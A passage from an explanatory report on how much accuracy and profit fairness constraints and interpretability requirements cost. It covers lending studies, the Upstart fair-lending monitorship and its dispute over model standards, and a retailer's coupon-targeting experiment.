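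In the previous section's worked example, one default also cancelled the profit from four good loans, yet equalising the same two shares cost 12.5% of profit. The main difference is the size of the gap, which was 27 percentage points in the example and six here, so the Philadelphia lender did not have to go nearly as far below its break-even point.

Replacing logistic regression with XGBoost raised profit by about 1%, so XGBoost with the constraint still earned more than logistic regression without it. Meursault and colleagues suggest introducing XGBoost and the constraint together, but a lender that could have adopted XGBoost without the constraint still loses 0.6% of profit.

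Borrowers also bear some of the cost. According to the study, the constraint raised the share of people in lower-income areas who would get a loan and repay it from 58.6% to 68.2%, and the share who would get a loan and default from 2.3% to 4.1%. But these figures do not fit the reported loss. With one default cancelling four good loans, the 9.6-point rise in good loans more than makes up for the 1.8-point rise in defaults, so the lender's profit should have gone up. It would fall only if each default cancelled more than five good loans. The reported 0.6% loss is good evidence that the cost was small, but the exact figure is doubtful.

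It is also unclear whether a US lender could do this lawfully, because neighbourhood is often a close proxy for race. Meursault and colleagues point to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as one possible route, since it allows *special purpose credit programs*, in which a lender with a written plan may favour people who would otherwise be unlikely to get credit.

### Forbidding the use of a protected trait

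A ban on using race or gender is also a constraint, because it excludes information that might improve the predictions. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) examined the effects of such a ban at a large US online lending platform. They had repayment records for 79,251 three-year loans made in 2019 and all the variables the platform's risk model uses. The platform did not share the model's scores, so the researchers built two models of their own, one without race and gender and one with estimates of both.

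The model had an AUC of 0.665 without race and gender and 0.667 with them, a difference well within the margin of error. The ban on using these traits therefore hardly affected how well the model ranked borrowers overall, but it led the model to underestimate the risk of default for Black borrowers and overestimate it for women.

The platform's actual returns fit this pattern. It earned 7.7% a year on loans to Black borrowers, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 8.3% on loans to men and 9.1% on loans to women. The platform was aiming for higher returns from Black borrowers and men, who were among the riskier groups, so a deliberate choice to accept lower returns from safer customers doesn't explain these gaps.

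The researchers estimate that if the platform could use race and gender, its approval rate would fall by three percentage points for Black applicants and rise by 1.5 points for women. Average interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men. The researchers do not estimate how much total profit the platform would gain.

In *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, Stephanie Kelley, Anton Ovchinnikov and two co-authors estimated how antidiscrimination laws affect a lender's profit, considering only gender. They simulated a lender under different countries' laws, using data from Home Credit, an international consumer lender. Ovchinnikov reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias* that banning the use of gender lowered profit by about 0.25% in the simulation and made discrimination nearly 2.8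 times as large.

Ovchinnikov explains the result with an example. Suppose a woman with three years of work experience is as likely to repay as a man with five, and both just qualify for a loan. A model without gender as an input gives everyone with three years' experience the same estimate. Because most past borrowers were men, that estimate is close to the one that fits a man, and the lender refuses women who would have repaid.

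Predicting each applicant's gender from other variables worked up to 91% of the time. Using the predicted gender reduced discrimination by almost 70% and raised profit by 0.15%. A US lender could hardly do this, since the prediction would be a close proxy for gender. Giving women more weight in the training data also reduced discrimination, but it led the model to approve some men who were bad risks, which reduced profit.

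In *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, Höltgen and Oliver (2025) concluded that leaving out a protected trait usually makes decisions fairer. They trained pairs of models with and without sex, race or citizenship on US census data and on Swiss records of job seekers. Leaving out the trait never lowered accuracy by more than 1%, and it narrowed the gap in favourable predictions between groups by 15% to 80%.

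Researchers used Swiss data to imitate an Austrian scheme that would have denied job training to people with very poor prospects of finding work. A gradient boosting model that used gender put 8.3% of women and 3.9% of men in that category. Without gender, the shares were 6.1% and 4.5%, and the AUC fell only from 0.700 to 0.697.

The two results are compatible. They differ partly because the studies used different measures of fairness. Höltgen and Oliver compared how often each group received a favourable prediction, while Kelley and her co-authors compared how often approved men and approved women repaid. The groups' past outcomes also differ between the datasets, and using a trait moves a model's predictions for each group towards that group's past outcomes. Women in the Home Credit data repay more reliably than men, so using gender makes predictions more favourable to them. Women in the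 census data are less likely than men to earn more than $50,000, so using gender to predict high incomes makes predictions less favourable to them.

In the audit by Coots and colleagues, the ban on using race and gender helps Black borrowers but hurts women, so whether such a ban makes lending fairer depends on the group and the measure. Kelley and her co-authors found that such a ban cost the lender little profit. The other two studies found that it hardly changed how well the models predicted, probably because the other variables already contain most of the same information.

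### Choosing a fixed number of people

Some of the lowest estimates come from programmes that can help only a set number of people. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four such problems:

- A Kansas county wanted to offer mental health support to the 500 people most at risk of going back to jail.
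- The city of San José had too few inspectors to check all 4,500 of its apartment buildings and similar properties every year.
- El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students in one region who were most likely to drop out.
- A US crowdfunding site for schools could, in a scenario the researchers made up, advise 1,000 projects that were at risk of going unfunded.

The baseline in each case was a list of the highest-scoring people, properties or projects. The measure of performance was *precision*, the share of the list that really had the problem. The constraint was equal *recall*, meaning the list had to include the same share of the real cases in each group. Without the constraint, recall in Kansas was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and the disparities among Salvadoran students were larger.

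The researchers equalised recall by setting a separate cut-off for each group. They chose the cut-offs on one period's data and tested them on a later period. Disparities shrank substantially, and precision never changed by more than one percentage point. In Kansas, one point is five of the 500 places. None of the four differences was statistically significant, but the small size of the changes is stronger evidence that little precision was lost, because a test on a few time periods can easily miss a small loss.

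A constraint reduces precision only slightly here because it only swaps people near the cut-off. Suppose the last people on the list from one group have a 50% chance of returning to jail, and the first people left off from the other group have a 48% chance. Swapping 50 such pairs loses one correct choice on average, or 0.2 percentage points of precision on a list of 500. A wrong choice also wastes at most one place in the programme, whereas a lender that approves the wrong person can lose several times what it would have earned from the right one.

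LinkedIn tested a constraint of this kind on real users of its recruiter tool, which ranks the people who match a search by how likely contacting them is to lead to a hire. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019) describes how the company reordered the results. For each search, the system calculates the proportions of men and women among everyone who matches. It then fills the top of the list with the highest-scoring candidates while keeping each gender's share close to those proportions.

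For three weeks in 2018, a random half of several hundred thousand recruiters saw the reordered lists, and the other half saw lists ranked by score alone. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates answered positively both stayed within 1% of the baseline, and neither change was statistically significant.

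The test is especially useful because it measured how people responded to candidates whom the old ranking would have placed lower. Its main weakness is that it counted messages rather than hires, so it could have missed a decline in how well candidates suited the jobs. Recruiters may also look well beyond the top few names, which would make a candidate's position in the ranking matter less than a refusal does to a loan applicant.

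### Comparing the estimates

The table groups the estimates by type of evidence. In a simulation, researchers convert predictions into profit using assumed gains and losses. With historical data alone, they compare predictions with recorded outcomes. In a live test, the firm changes real decisions and observes the results.

| Study | Constraint | Baseline | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulations** | | | |
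| Kozodoi and colleagues | Error-rate gap between age groups below 0.2 | Most profitable model tested | 4.91% of profit |
| Kozodoi and colleagues | No error-rate gap | Most profitable model tested | More than 35% of profit |
| Meursault and colleagues | Equal approval of repayers across neighbourhoods | One cut-off for everyone | About 0.6% of profit |
| INSEAD Knowledge | No use of gender | Model that uses gender | About 0.25% of profit |
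| **Historical data** | | | |
| Coots and colleagues | No use of race or gender | Model that uses both | 0.002 of AUC |
| Höltgen and Oliver | No use of sex, race or citizenship | Model that uses the trait | Under 1% of accuracy; up to 0.003 of AUC in the job-training case |
| *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* | No detectable gap between men and women | Poorly tuned decision tree | 0.007 to 0.167 of AUC |
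| Narla | Equal predicted pass rates across racial groups | Same model with a 50% cut-off | 0.010 to 0.159 of accuracy, including a change of objective |
| Rodolfa and colleagues | Equal recall | Highest scores | At most 1 percentage point of precision |
| **Live test** | | | |
| *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* | Representative gender mix | Ranking by score alone | No significant change in messages (within 1%) |

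Leaving out a protected trait changed AUC by only 0.002 in US lending and 0.003 in Swiss job placement. These two results are the most closely comparable, since they measure nearly the same thing. The four public programmes are also comparable with one another, because the researchers used the same constraint, method and measure in each.

The profit percentages are not comparable because the studies use different default costs and different constraints. A default cancels the profit from about one good loan in the calculations of Kozodoi and colleagues and about four in those of Meursault and colleagues. The 4.91% loss comes from limiting the error-rate gap to just under 0.2. The Philadelphia lender's approval rates for borrowers who repay differed by only 0.06 between groups before any constraint, and closing that gap reduced profit by 0.6%. A lender with a large initial gap and costly defaults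 would probably lose much more profit than either figure suggests.

None of the lending studies tested a constraint on new applicants. They assume that a lender's actions would not change who applies or how likely those people are to repay. But a lender that became more generous to one group might attract more applicants from it, including some whom other lenders had turned down for reasons missing from its own data. It might also gain good customers whom those lenders had overlooked. It is impossible to tell from old records which effect would be larger.

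## The Upstart monitorship: what a fairer model would have cost a lending platform

Researchers who study lending usually have to build their own models. Even Coots and colleagues, who had a platform's repayment records, worked without its risk scores. The law firm Relman Colfax had more access as Upstart's monitor. It searched for fairer versions of a model in commercial use and estimated what two of them would have cost or earned each business involved.

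### A dispute over college data

Upstart's model uses information about applicants' education as well as their credit records. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that similar applicants paid more if they had attended a college that mainly served Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this, and several senators wrote to the company about it. On 1 December 2020, Upstart agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, that Relman Colfax would test the model and publish reports. Upstart paid for the work, according to American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?*

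Before the monitor tested Upstart's model, the company stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and grouped them by graduates' incomes instead. It also adjusted the incomes so that colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one minority group had the same average as other colleges. The monitor's estimates therefore leave out any loss these changes caused.

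The main tests covered people who applied in the first quarter of 2021 and met at least one partner bank's minimum conditions. In these tests, the monitor assigned everyone the same loan amount and term so that differences in what people asked for would not affect the results. The adverse impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in that quarter and in two later quarters. No other group the monitor tested fell below that threshold. The exact ratios are confidential.

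### How the monitor searched

The monitor looked for combinations of Upstart's existing variables that would narrow the gap in approvals without making the predictions much worse. Relman Colfax's second report, from November 2021, describes the procedure:

1. Take a copy of the model that predicts default and early repayment, and drop some of its variables.
2. Retune the settings that govern training, because the best settings for the full set of variables may not suit a smaller set.
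3. Retrain the model, then measure its error and the disparities between groups.
4. Retrain the promising candidates in Upstart's own systems, and run their predictions through the pricing and approval steps.

An optimisation program chose which combinations of variables to try, because even 100 variables have more than 10³⁰ possible subsets, too many to test. Dropping a variable narrows the gap with little loss of accuracy if the variable differs a lot between groups but adds little to the predictions, for instance because other variables contain most of the same information.

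The monitor also set conditions to protect other groups. An alternative model could not push another group's AIR below 0.90, significantly worsen an AIR already below 0.90, or predict risk much less accurately for a protected group. Small drops were acceptable if the AIR stayed above that threshold. In the monitor's hypothetical example, a model that raises the AIR for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 could pass even if the AIR for women falls from 0.99 to 0.98.

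This search could only remove information, not add new data such as the rent records that reduced the trade-offs of fairness in the earlier example. It also aimed to reduce disparities in predicted default but not in predicted early repayment. A broader search might have found an alternative with smaller trade-offs.

### Two fairer models

Most candidate models either raised the error too much or did not improve on the other models' approval ratios. In its third report, from September 2022, Relman Colfax focused on two that did better, Model 2 and Model 4. It measured their error with Upstart's metric, which combines default and early repayment. The formula and the baseline's score are confidential, so an outsider cannot tell whether a point is a large or small part of the total error.

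| Compared with the baseline | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| AIR for Black applicants | Higher, but apparently still below 0.90 | At least 0.90 |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Partners' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Partners' annual return | −0.45 percentage points | −1.27 percentage points |

Judging by Model 4, reaching the monitor's threshold of 0.90 would have cost the partners, the banks and investors that fund the loans, roughly an eighth of their profit. Model 2 would have cost less than a third as much but closed only part of the gap.

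Both models would have approved more Black applicants and lowered the average interest rate for Black borrowers. Upstart would have gained too, because it collects a fee for every loan an applicant accepts. The partners would have funded more loans but earned less in total. If the loan and profit figures describe the same simulated lending, profit per loan would have fallen by about 7% under Model 2 and 21% under Model 4.

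Whether Upstart could have compensated its partners depends on how its fees compare with their profit, and the real figures are confidential. If the partners expect $100 of profit for every $100 Upstart earns in fees, Model 2 would cost them $3.60 and bring Upstart an extra $3.70. Upstart could then cover their loss by lowering its fees and still come out slightly ahead, ignoring the expense of handling more loans. Under the same assumption, Model 4 would cost the partners $12.20 and bring Upstart only $10.50. If fees are small compared with the partners' profit, both models would have reduced the combined earnings.

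Upstart could not safely have collected its fees while its partners took the losses. Investors set a target return for the loans they fund, and Upstart prices the loans to meet it. If the loans kept missing that target, investors would probably put their money elsewhere.

New borrowers might also lose if they took on loans they could not repay. Model 2 identified defaulters as well as the baseline did, which suggests that its extra error came mostly from predicting early repayment. That would hurt investors' returns without putting more borrowers into default. However, the comparison is incomplete because it measured only how well the models separated likely defaulters from likely repayers. A model can do this well and still overestimate or underestimate borrowers' risk, which affects the interest rate. Model 4 missed more people who would default but wrongly flagged fewer who would repay.

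### How far to trust the profit figures

To calculate profit, the monitor treated the baseline's predictions as each applicant's true risk. Suppose the baseline gives an applicant a 15% chance of default and the alternative gives 12%. The calculation treats the alternative's lower interest rate as too low, even if 12% is closer to the truth. If the alternative predicts a higher risk than the baseline, the applicant is offered a higher rate and is more likely to decline. The accepted loans therefore include a disproportionate number that seem underpriced. Almost any alternative would look less profitable per loan than the baseline under this method, so the estimates probably overstate the loss.

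Past defaults support the same conclusion. When the monitor checked all three models against loans from 2017 and early 2018, each predicted more defaults than had occurred, and Model 4 was the closest. If the baseline also overestimates the risk of the people whom only the fairer models approve, lending to them would be more profitable than calculated. But this check was weak, because its loans came from the data the monitor had used to build the models.

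The estimated loss is also uncertain because repayment records are missing for refused applicants. The monitor thought that applicants who would have repaid might offset some of the loss, but those who would have defaulted could also add to it.

The monitor also used different pricing rules for the approval ratios and the profit figures. It calculated the ratios for 100,000 applicants using rules that Upstart supplied at the start, and the profit figures for 567,000 applicants using rules that Upstart considered more realistic. All the applications date from early 2021, when interest rates were very low and pandemic relief was helping many households pay their debts. The same models might have cost more or less in an ordinary year.

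Neither model went into use. Upstart updated its lending model before the monitor finished, so the monitor recommended that Upstart use the monitor's method for future updates, rather than adopt Model 2. The monitor had not yet checked whether Model 2 met one of its own conditions, which was that accuracy not be much lower for any protected group.

### When are two models equally good?

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2 and would have rejected Model 4. Upstart did not accept the standard behind that choice. The two disagreed about how to use the results of repeated tests.

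Upstart divides its loan records into equal parts, trains a model on all but one of them, and measures the error on the part it left out. It repeats this until it has tested the model on every part. The results vary, because some parts contain borrowers whose behaviour is harder to predict. Here is an invented example with five parts:

| Test set | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
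| Baseline's error | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 100 |
| Alternative's error | 84 | 95 | 105 | 115 | 126 | 105 |
| Difference | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

The monitor's standard starts from the uncertainty in the baseline's average error. The five baseline errors have a standard deviation of 15.8, which divided by the square root of five gives a standard error of 7.1. The monitor would therefore treat any average from 92.9 to 107.1 as within the baseline's likely range. The alternative's average of 105 is within that range, so the alternative passes.

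Upstart takes the difference between the two models' errors on each test set. These differences average 5, with a standard error of 0.3, so the alternative is almost certainly worse on borrowers like these. The hard test sets raise both models' errors, which widens the monitor's range but hardly affects the differences.

The monitor used five test sets to calculate a standard error of 10 points for Upstart's real model. Model 2 was 4.8 points worse, within one standard error, and Model 4 was 15.3 points worse, outside it. A range of two standard errors, or 20 points, would have included both models, but the monitor thought the narrower range was easier to defend.

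Upstart is right about the statistics. A consistent difference is real even when it is smaller than the normal variation. If a commute takes between 80 and 120 minutes depending on traffic, a route that always takes five minutes longer is still slower.

The width of the monitor's range also depends on the amount of testing, which seems a poor basis for a lender's legal duty. With 15 test sets, as Upstart normally uses, the standard error would be about 5 points, although the monitor thought this too small because the results are not fully independent. Model 2 would still barely pass. With enough data, the range could become so narrow that almost any loss of accuracy would fail. A careless lender with few test results would have a wide range and would have to accept much less accurate models.

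But the monitor's best argument is that a real difference can still be too small to matter. Upstart's own practice partly supports this. It typically wants an ordinary update to bring an improvement of at least one point, because a smaller gain would not justify the work. By the same reasoning, it could ignore a loss of less than one point, but that allowance would not be enough to admit Model 2.

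Relman Colfax reports that some other lenders tolerate a larger loss of accuracy, rejecting an alternative model only if it lowers a measure such as KS by more than a set amount, for example 5%. If that 5% is relative, KS could fall from 0.40 to 0.38. Some lenders take the threshold from their routine checks of model performance. If a lender keeps using a model whose KS is 5% lower on new data than it was in development, it is hard to argue that the same drop is unacceptable when the purpose is to reduce a disparity. Upstart replied that its position differs from a bank's because it depends on outside lenders and investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy.

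The monitor argued that the law does not require an alternative model to perform identically to the baseline. The test in the official commentary on the credit regulation was whether a business need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less harmful means. In employment cases, US courts have let employers treat test scores within a certain band as equal, reasoning that small differences mean little. The monitor conceded that a court might instead agree with Upstart and require an alternative to match the baseline's measured accuracy.

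A better standard would combine parts of both positions: the parties could agree on the largest acceptable loss, preferably in money, and then use Upstart's paired comparison to test whether an alternative stays within it. The monitor did not want to prescribe a number for future models, but Upstart's *The State of Fair-Lending Testing* suggests that regulators could define an acceptable loss of accuracy.

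### A test on later loans

Even a clear difference on old data might disappear once the economy and the applicants change. To test this, the monitor trained a baseline model and a fairer alternative on about four years of loans made before December 2018. On other loans from 2014 to 2018, the alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the baseline's. On loans from the first quarter of 2019, it was only 0.4 points higher. The monitor split those 2019 loans into five parts, and the alternative did better than the baseline on two of them.

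The test had a data leak. The monitor used all of Upstart's loans up to early 2021, including those it later tested the models on, to decide which variables the alternative should drop. The choice could therefore have favoured variables that happened to work well for the 2019 loans. The monitor said it could not tell whether the leak had changed the result, or in which direction. The leak probably does not explain the whole improvement, because the 2014 to 2018 test loans also influenced the choice, and the alternative was clearly worse on those.

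A more serious weakness is that the test covers one quarter of loans and a simplified version of Upstart's model. Many borrowers were still repaying in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted normal repayment. The result shows that a gap of 8.9 points can almost vanish, but not how often this happens.

If such gaps usually vanished, Upstart would also have a weaker case for its own updates, because it relies on similar tests to justify them. If an advantage of 8.9 points doesn't last, an update that improves the error by one or two points may not be worth much either. Upstart could check this by comparing the gains it expected from past updates with how the loans performed, which would be better evidence than the monitor's single experiment.

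### The impasse and what Upstart adopted

The two sides never agreed on a standard, and the monitorship ended in March 2024. In its final report, the monitor, Relman Colfax, warned that an elaborate testing programme risks becoming "window-dressing" if the lender insists on equal measured performance. It argued that such a lender will rarely adopt a fairer model, because fairer models usually score slightly worse.

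Stephen Hayes, who led the law firm's team, told American Banker that lenders are "probably kidding" themselves if they think half a percentage point on a performance measure decides whether they make a profit. This is a fair point about the uncertainty of forecasts, but a less convincing answer to the estimate for Model 2, under which the partners stood to lose 3.6% of their profit if the baseline was right. Nat Hoopes, Upstart's head of public policy, said that bank regulators had shown no sign of being comfortable with less accurate predictions of default, and recalled the careless lending that preceded the subprime mortgage crisis. His objection applies less to Model 2, which identified defaulters as well as the baseline did.

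Upstart adopted most of the monitor's other recommendations. It now tests for disparate impact before every update and looks for alternatives whenever a group's AIR is significantly below 0.90. It also adopted the monitor's conditions for protecting other groups.

Upstart also developed its own search method, based on adversarial debiasing, which Kozodoi and colleagues had tested. Because of the operational costs, it planned to use this method to reduce disparate impact only when the AIR was below 0.80. Between 0.80 and 0.90, it would use a more traditional search unless the model also overestimated a protected group's risk of default. A cheaper search may miss alternatives that a better one would find, so saving on the search could leave some disparities in place. The monitor recommended using the new method whenever the AIR was below 0.90, but did not verify how well it works.

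The parties also discussed a special purpose credit programme, in which Upstart would have offered lower interest rates to disadvantaged applicants, identified by neighbourhood. Each lending partner would have decided whether to take part. The monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to work on the programme or endorse it, and gave no view on its merits.

In a joint announcement at the end of the monitorship, Upstart (2024) said its own measures achieve "the same fairness objectives" as those the monitor recommended. Its public figures do not show whether that is true. Upstart's *2025 Access to Credit Report* compares its model with a "traditional" seven-input model. In a simulation of all 2025 applicants, Upstart's model approved 41% more applicants overall and 52% more Black applicants.

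These figures imply that the ratio of the approval rate for Black applicants to the rate for all applicants was about 8% higher under Upstart's model than under the traditional model. For example, a ratio of 0.70 under the traditional model would have risen to about 0.75. This comparison, which Upstart designed, suggests that its model is fairer than a simple one. It does not resolve the dispute over Model 2, because it gives no AIR and does not compare Upstart's model with a fairer version of itself.

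The legal pressure to adopt such a model has since weakened. Effective 21 July 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its credit regulation, along with the commentary that had supported the monitor's argument. The bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The change also added restrictions on special purpose credit programmes like the one Upstart had proposed, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

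Upstart's own share of the cost may be growing, since it would bear the losses from a less accurate model on any loans it keeps. *Fair Value Measurement*, a note to the company's accounts, values the loans on its balance sheet at about $985 million at the end of 2025. Law360's *Upstart Gets OCC's Conditional Approval For Bank Charter* reports that Upstart has also won conditional approval for a national bank. According to Pape (2026), in *Who loses when Upstart becomes its own lender?*, the new bank will replace the partner banks as the platform's main lender, while investors will continue to buy loans.

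## Accuracy and profit lost when a model must be interpretable

In most of the recent credit data, an interpretable model that adds up the separate effects of many variables predicts almost as well as a complex one. A model limited to a few variables can do much worse, unless one of them is a credit score.

### What simple models leave out

The traditional scorecard is a logistic regression. If p is the chance of default and x₁ to x_d are the applicant's characteristics, then

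ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d.

In logistic regression, each extra unit of a characteristic multiplies the odds of default by the same factor. On its own, it can't represent a risk that falls and then rises. For example, people with no credit cards and people with ten might both be riskier than people with two. Scorecards can represent this pattern by dividing a characteristic into ranges and giving each range its own points.

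An additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d).

A person can read an additive model one curve at a time. A scorecard with ranges is an additive model whose curves consist of flat steps. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) describes this type of model as the most common in financial risk scoring.

Neither model can represent an interaction, where the effect of one characteristic depends on another. The table shows two invented cases, each with four equally common kinds of borrower, and the estimates from the additive model that best fits each case.

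| Missed payments | Card use | Case 1: default rate | Case 1: additive estimate | Case 2: default rate | Case 2: additive estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Light | 5% | 3% | 4% | 2% |
| No | Heavy | 10% | 12% | 2% | 4% |
| Yes | Light | 10% | 12% | 10% | 12% |
| Yes | Heavy | 40% | 38% | 30% | 28% |

In case 1, missed payments and heavy card use together raise the risk of default more than their separate effects imply. The additive model gets the default rates slightly wrong but still ranks the borrowers correctly, so its AUC is as high as any model's. In case 2, heavy card use goes with a lower risk of default among people who have never missed a payment, perhaps because they put everyday spending on the card and pay it off. The additive model ranks those people in the wrong order, which lowers the AUC from 0.776 to 0.764.

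Even then, a lender that breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment makes the same decisions with either model, approving the first three kinds of borrower and refusing the fourth. Ignoring an interaction changes approvals only if it moves someone across the cut-off, although a lender that sets interest rates by risk would also misprice some loans.

A short rule has the opposite strengths to a scorecard. "Refuse anyone who has missed a payment and uses the card heavily" captures an interaction exactly, but it sorts people into a few groups and cannot rank them within a group. It also cannot add up many weak signs. If twenty characteristics each raise the risk a little, a three-clause rule uses only three of them, while a scorecard uses them all. A long list of rules or a large decision tree can represent almost anything, but if it grows large enough, nobody can follow it.

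### Accuracy gaps in credit data

In a 2015 benchmark that shaped expectations for a decade, Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods on several credit datasets. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) reports that in this benchmark, ensembles, which combine many models, had an AUC 0.03 to 0.05 higher than logistic regression.

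Kanziga and colleagues found a similar gap in data on Taiwanese credit card holders, and a smaller one in a survey of adults in four East African countries. The survey records whether people have a bank account, not whether they repay loans, so it is only indirect evidence about lending.

In other recent comparisons, interpretable models came much closer to matching black-box models. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, predicted default on credit cards that Americans had opened in 2012. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, trained models on Lending Club loans issued up to July 2015 and tested them on loans from the following three and a half years. Their models included an Explainable Boosting Machine, an additive model that learns a curve for each variable by fitting many small trees to one variable at a time.

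| Data | Variables | Logistic regression (AUC) | Additive model (AUC) | XGBoost (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 Taiwanese card holders (Kanziga and colleagues) | 23 | 0.719 | – | 0.775 |
| 23,524 East African adults (Kanziga and colleagues) | 10 | 0.854 | – | 0.873 |
| About 300,000 US credit files (Blattner and colleagues) | 518 | 0.863 | – | 0.867 |
| Lending Club loans (Schwartz and colleagues) | 87 | 0.665 | 0.674 | 0.669 |

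On Lending Club data, the additive model did slightly better than the more complex XGBoost. Schwartz and colleagues did not tune their models extensively, so XGBoost could probably have done better. But the additive model also beat logistic regression, which suggests that comparing a complex model only with logistic regression can overstate the loss from requiring interpretability. The Taiwanese and East African comparisons have this weakness. The loss depends on the best interpretable model available, so a gap of 0.056 from logistic regression is only an upper limit.

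### Is the gap usually negligible?

In 2019 Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, published *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, which calls for interpretable models instead. Zhong, Rudin and colleagues restate the case, arguing that post-hoc explanations are often unfaithful to the model, incomplete or misleading. They also argue that modern algorithms can find *sparse* models, which use few conditions, with accuracy comparable to complex ones. If so, a lender would lose little accuracy by using an interpretable model.

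An interpretable model could plausibly be about as accurate as a complex one, because many models can be equally accurate (model multiplicity) and one of them may well be simple. But simple models could lose more accuracy by comparison as lenders collect more data, because a complex model needs many examples to learn an interaction reliably.

The four comparisons show no sign of this. The largest gap is in a fairly small dataset with 23 variables, and one of the smallest is in the largest dataset, which has 518. Four datasets are too few to separate the effect of size from their other differences, but how analysts prepared the variables probably matters more. The Taiwanese data consist mainly of six months of bills, payments and payment history. Paying only a small share of a bill is an obvious warning sign, but logistic regression cannot divide one variable by another to calculate that share,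 while a set of trees can approximate it. US credit files already contain hundreds of such calculations, such as the percentage of a person's accounts that have ever been delinquent, so much of what a complex model would otherwise have to calculate is already in the data.

The number of variables in the interpretable model makes a much larger difference. Blattner and colleagues also report how much of the variation in repayment each model explains on new data. The figure for five variables can be calculated from the errors they report.

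| Model | Variation in repayment explained |
|---|---|
| Linear model, 5 variables | 15% |
| Logistic regression on one commercial credit score | 21% |
| Linear model, 518 variables | 26% |
| XGBoost, 518 variables | 28% |

XGBoost explains 13 percentage points more than the five-variable model. A linear model with all the variables recovers 11 of those points, so most of the gap comes from dropping 513 variables, and only two points come from giving up trees.

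Whether Rudin is right about this dataset therefore depends on what counts as interpretable. A compliance officer can check each weight in a model with 518 weights, but nobody can keep the whole calculation in mind. A five-variable formula is easy to follow but predicts worse than a single commercial score.

Schwartz and colleagues found that ten of their 87 variables were enough for almost full accuracy. One of the ten was the borrower's FICO score, a widely used commercial credit score that already summarises the person's credit file. The finding is therefore weaker support for short models than it looks, because one of the most important inputs to this readable model comes from another company's formula.

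Schwartz and colleagues also tested adding nine pairs of interacting variables to the additive model, which improved its F1 score, a measure of how well it identifies defaulters, by at most 0.4%. On the chart for one pair, small loans to high earners appeared riskier than large loans to low earners. This chart shows only a correction to the separate curves for income and loan size and means little without them, though Schwartz and colleagues treat the pattern as financially implausible. Interactions therefore have a practical drawback, because a reader has to combine several charts to understand a single prediction.

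Small gaps in AUC can still affect profit. In the Philadelphia study, replacing logistic regression with XGBoost raised simulated profit by about 1%. A large lender might find that gain worthwhile, even after paying for explanations of the model's decisions.

An interpretable model can also be easier to copy. A rival could submit many invented applications and use the reasons for each refusal to reconstruct the rules. Zhong and colleagues warn that firms may stay with complex models to avoid this, and they propose giving reasons that are true but narrower than the actual rule. If a lender refuses everyone with an income below $5,000, it could tell a refused 19-year-old that it refuses people who earn less than $5,000 and are 20 or younger. This makes the model harder to copy but could mislead the applicant into thinking that age mattered.

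### What a one-sentence rule costs a retailer

Profit figures for interpretable models are rare. The clearest comes from marketing. *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (Zhang, 2025) measures how much profit a retailer would lose if its whole policy had to fit in one sentence.

The data come from a 2003 experiment in which a US retailer of electronics and other durable goods mailed a $10 coupon to a random half of 176,961 households before December. The task was to decide who should get a coupon, using about 150 variables on past purchases. Zhang counted 45% of a customer's December spending as profit and subtracted 37 cents for each letter.

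Because the mailing was random, Zhang could estimate the profit from any policy, including policies the retailer never used. For each one, about half the customers had by chance received the treatment the policy would have given them. The estimate is

profit per customer = 2 × (total profit from matching customers) / (number of customers).

A lender's records do not allow this, because they never show whether refused applicants would have repaid.

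To build the sentences, Zhang turned each variable into simple conditions, such as "spent nothing in November" or "spent more than most November shoppers". A search program picked the most profitable single condition, kept it, and then looked for the best one to add with "and", "or" or "exclusive or". It could also negate a condition. Trying every three-condition sentence would take far too long, so this step-by-step search may have missed a better one. The resulting policy sends a coupon to customers who

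- bought a lot at Christmas in the past two years and did not spend a lot in spring, or
- spent little during the previous year's holiday promotion.

The complex alternatives included a neural network trained to choose the most profitable action directly and a causal forest, which uses many decision trees to estimate how each customer responds to a coupon. Zhang built all the policies using data from 80% of the customers and tested them on the rest.

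| Policy | Profit per customer |
|---|---|
| Neural network | $3.03 |
| Sentence learned from the data | $2.80 |
| Causal forest | $2.78 |
| Sentence simplified from the neural network | $2.59 |
| Coupon for everyone | $2.42 |

On new customers, the sentence earned 23 cents less than the neural network, a loss of 7.5%. The gap had been $1.09 on the data Zhang used to build the two policies, so a firm that compared them on that data would have greatly overestimated the profit lost by using the sentence.

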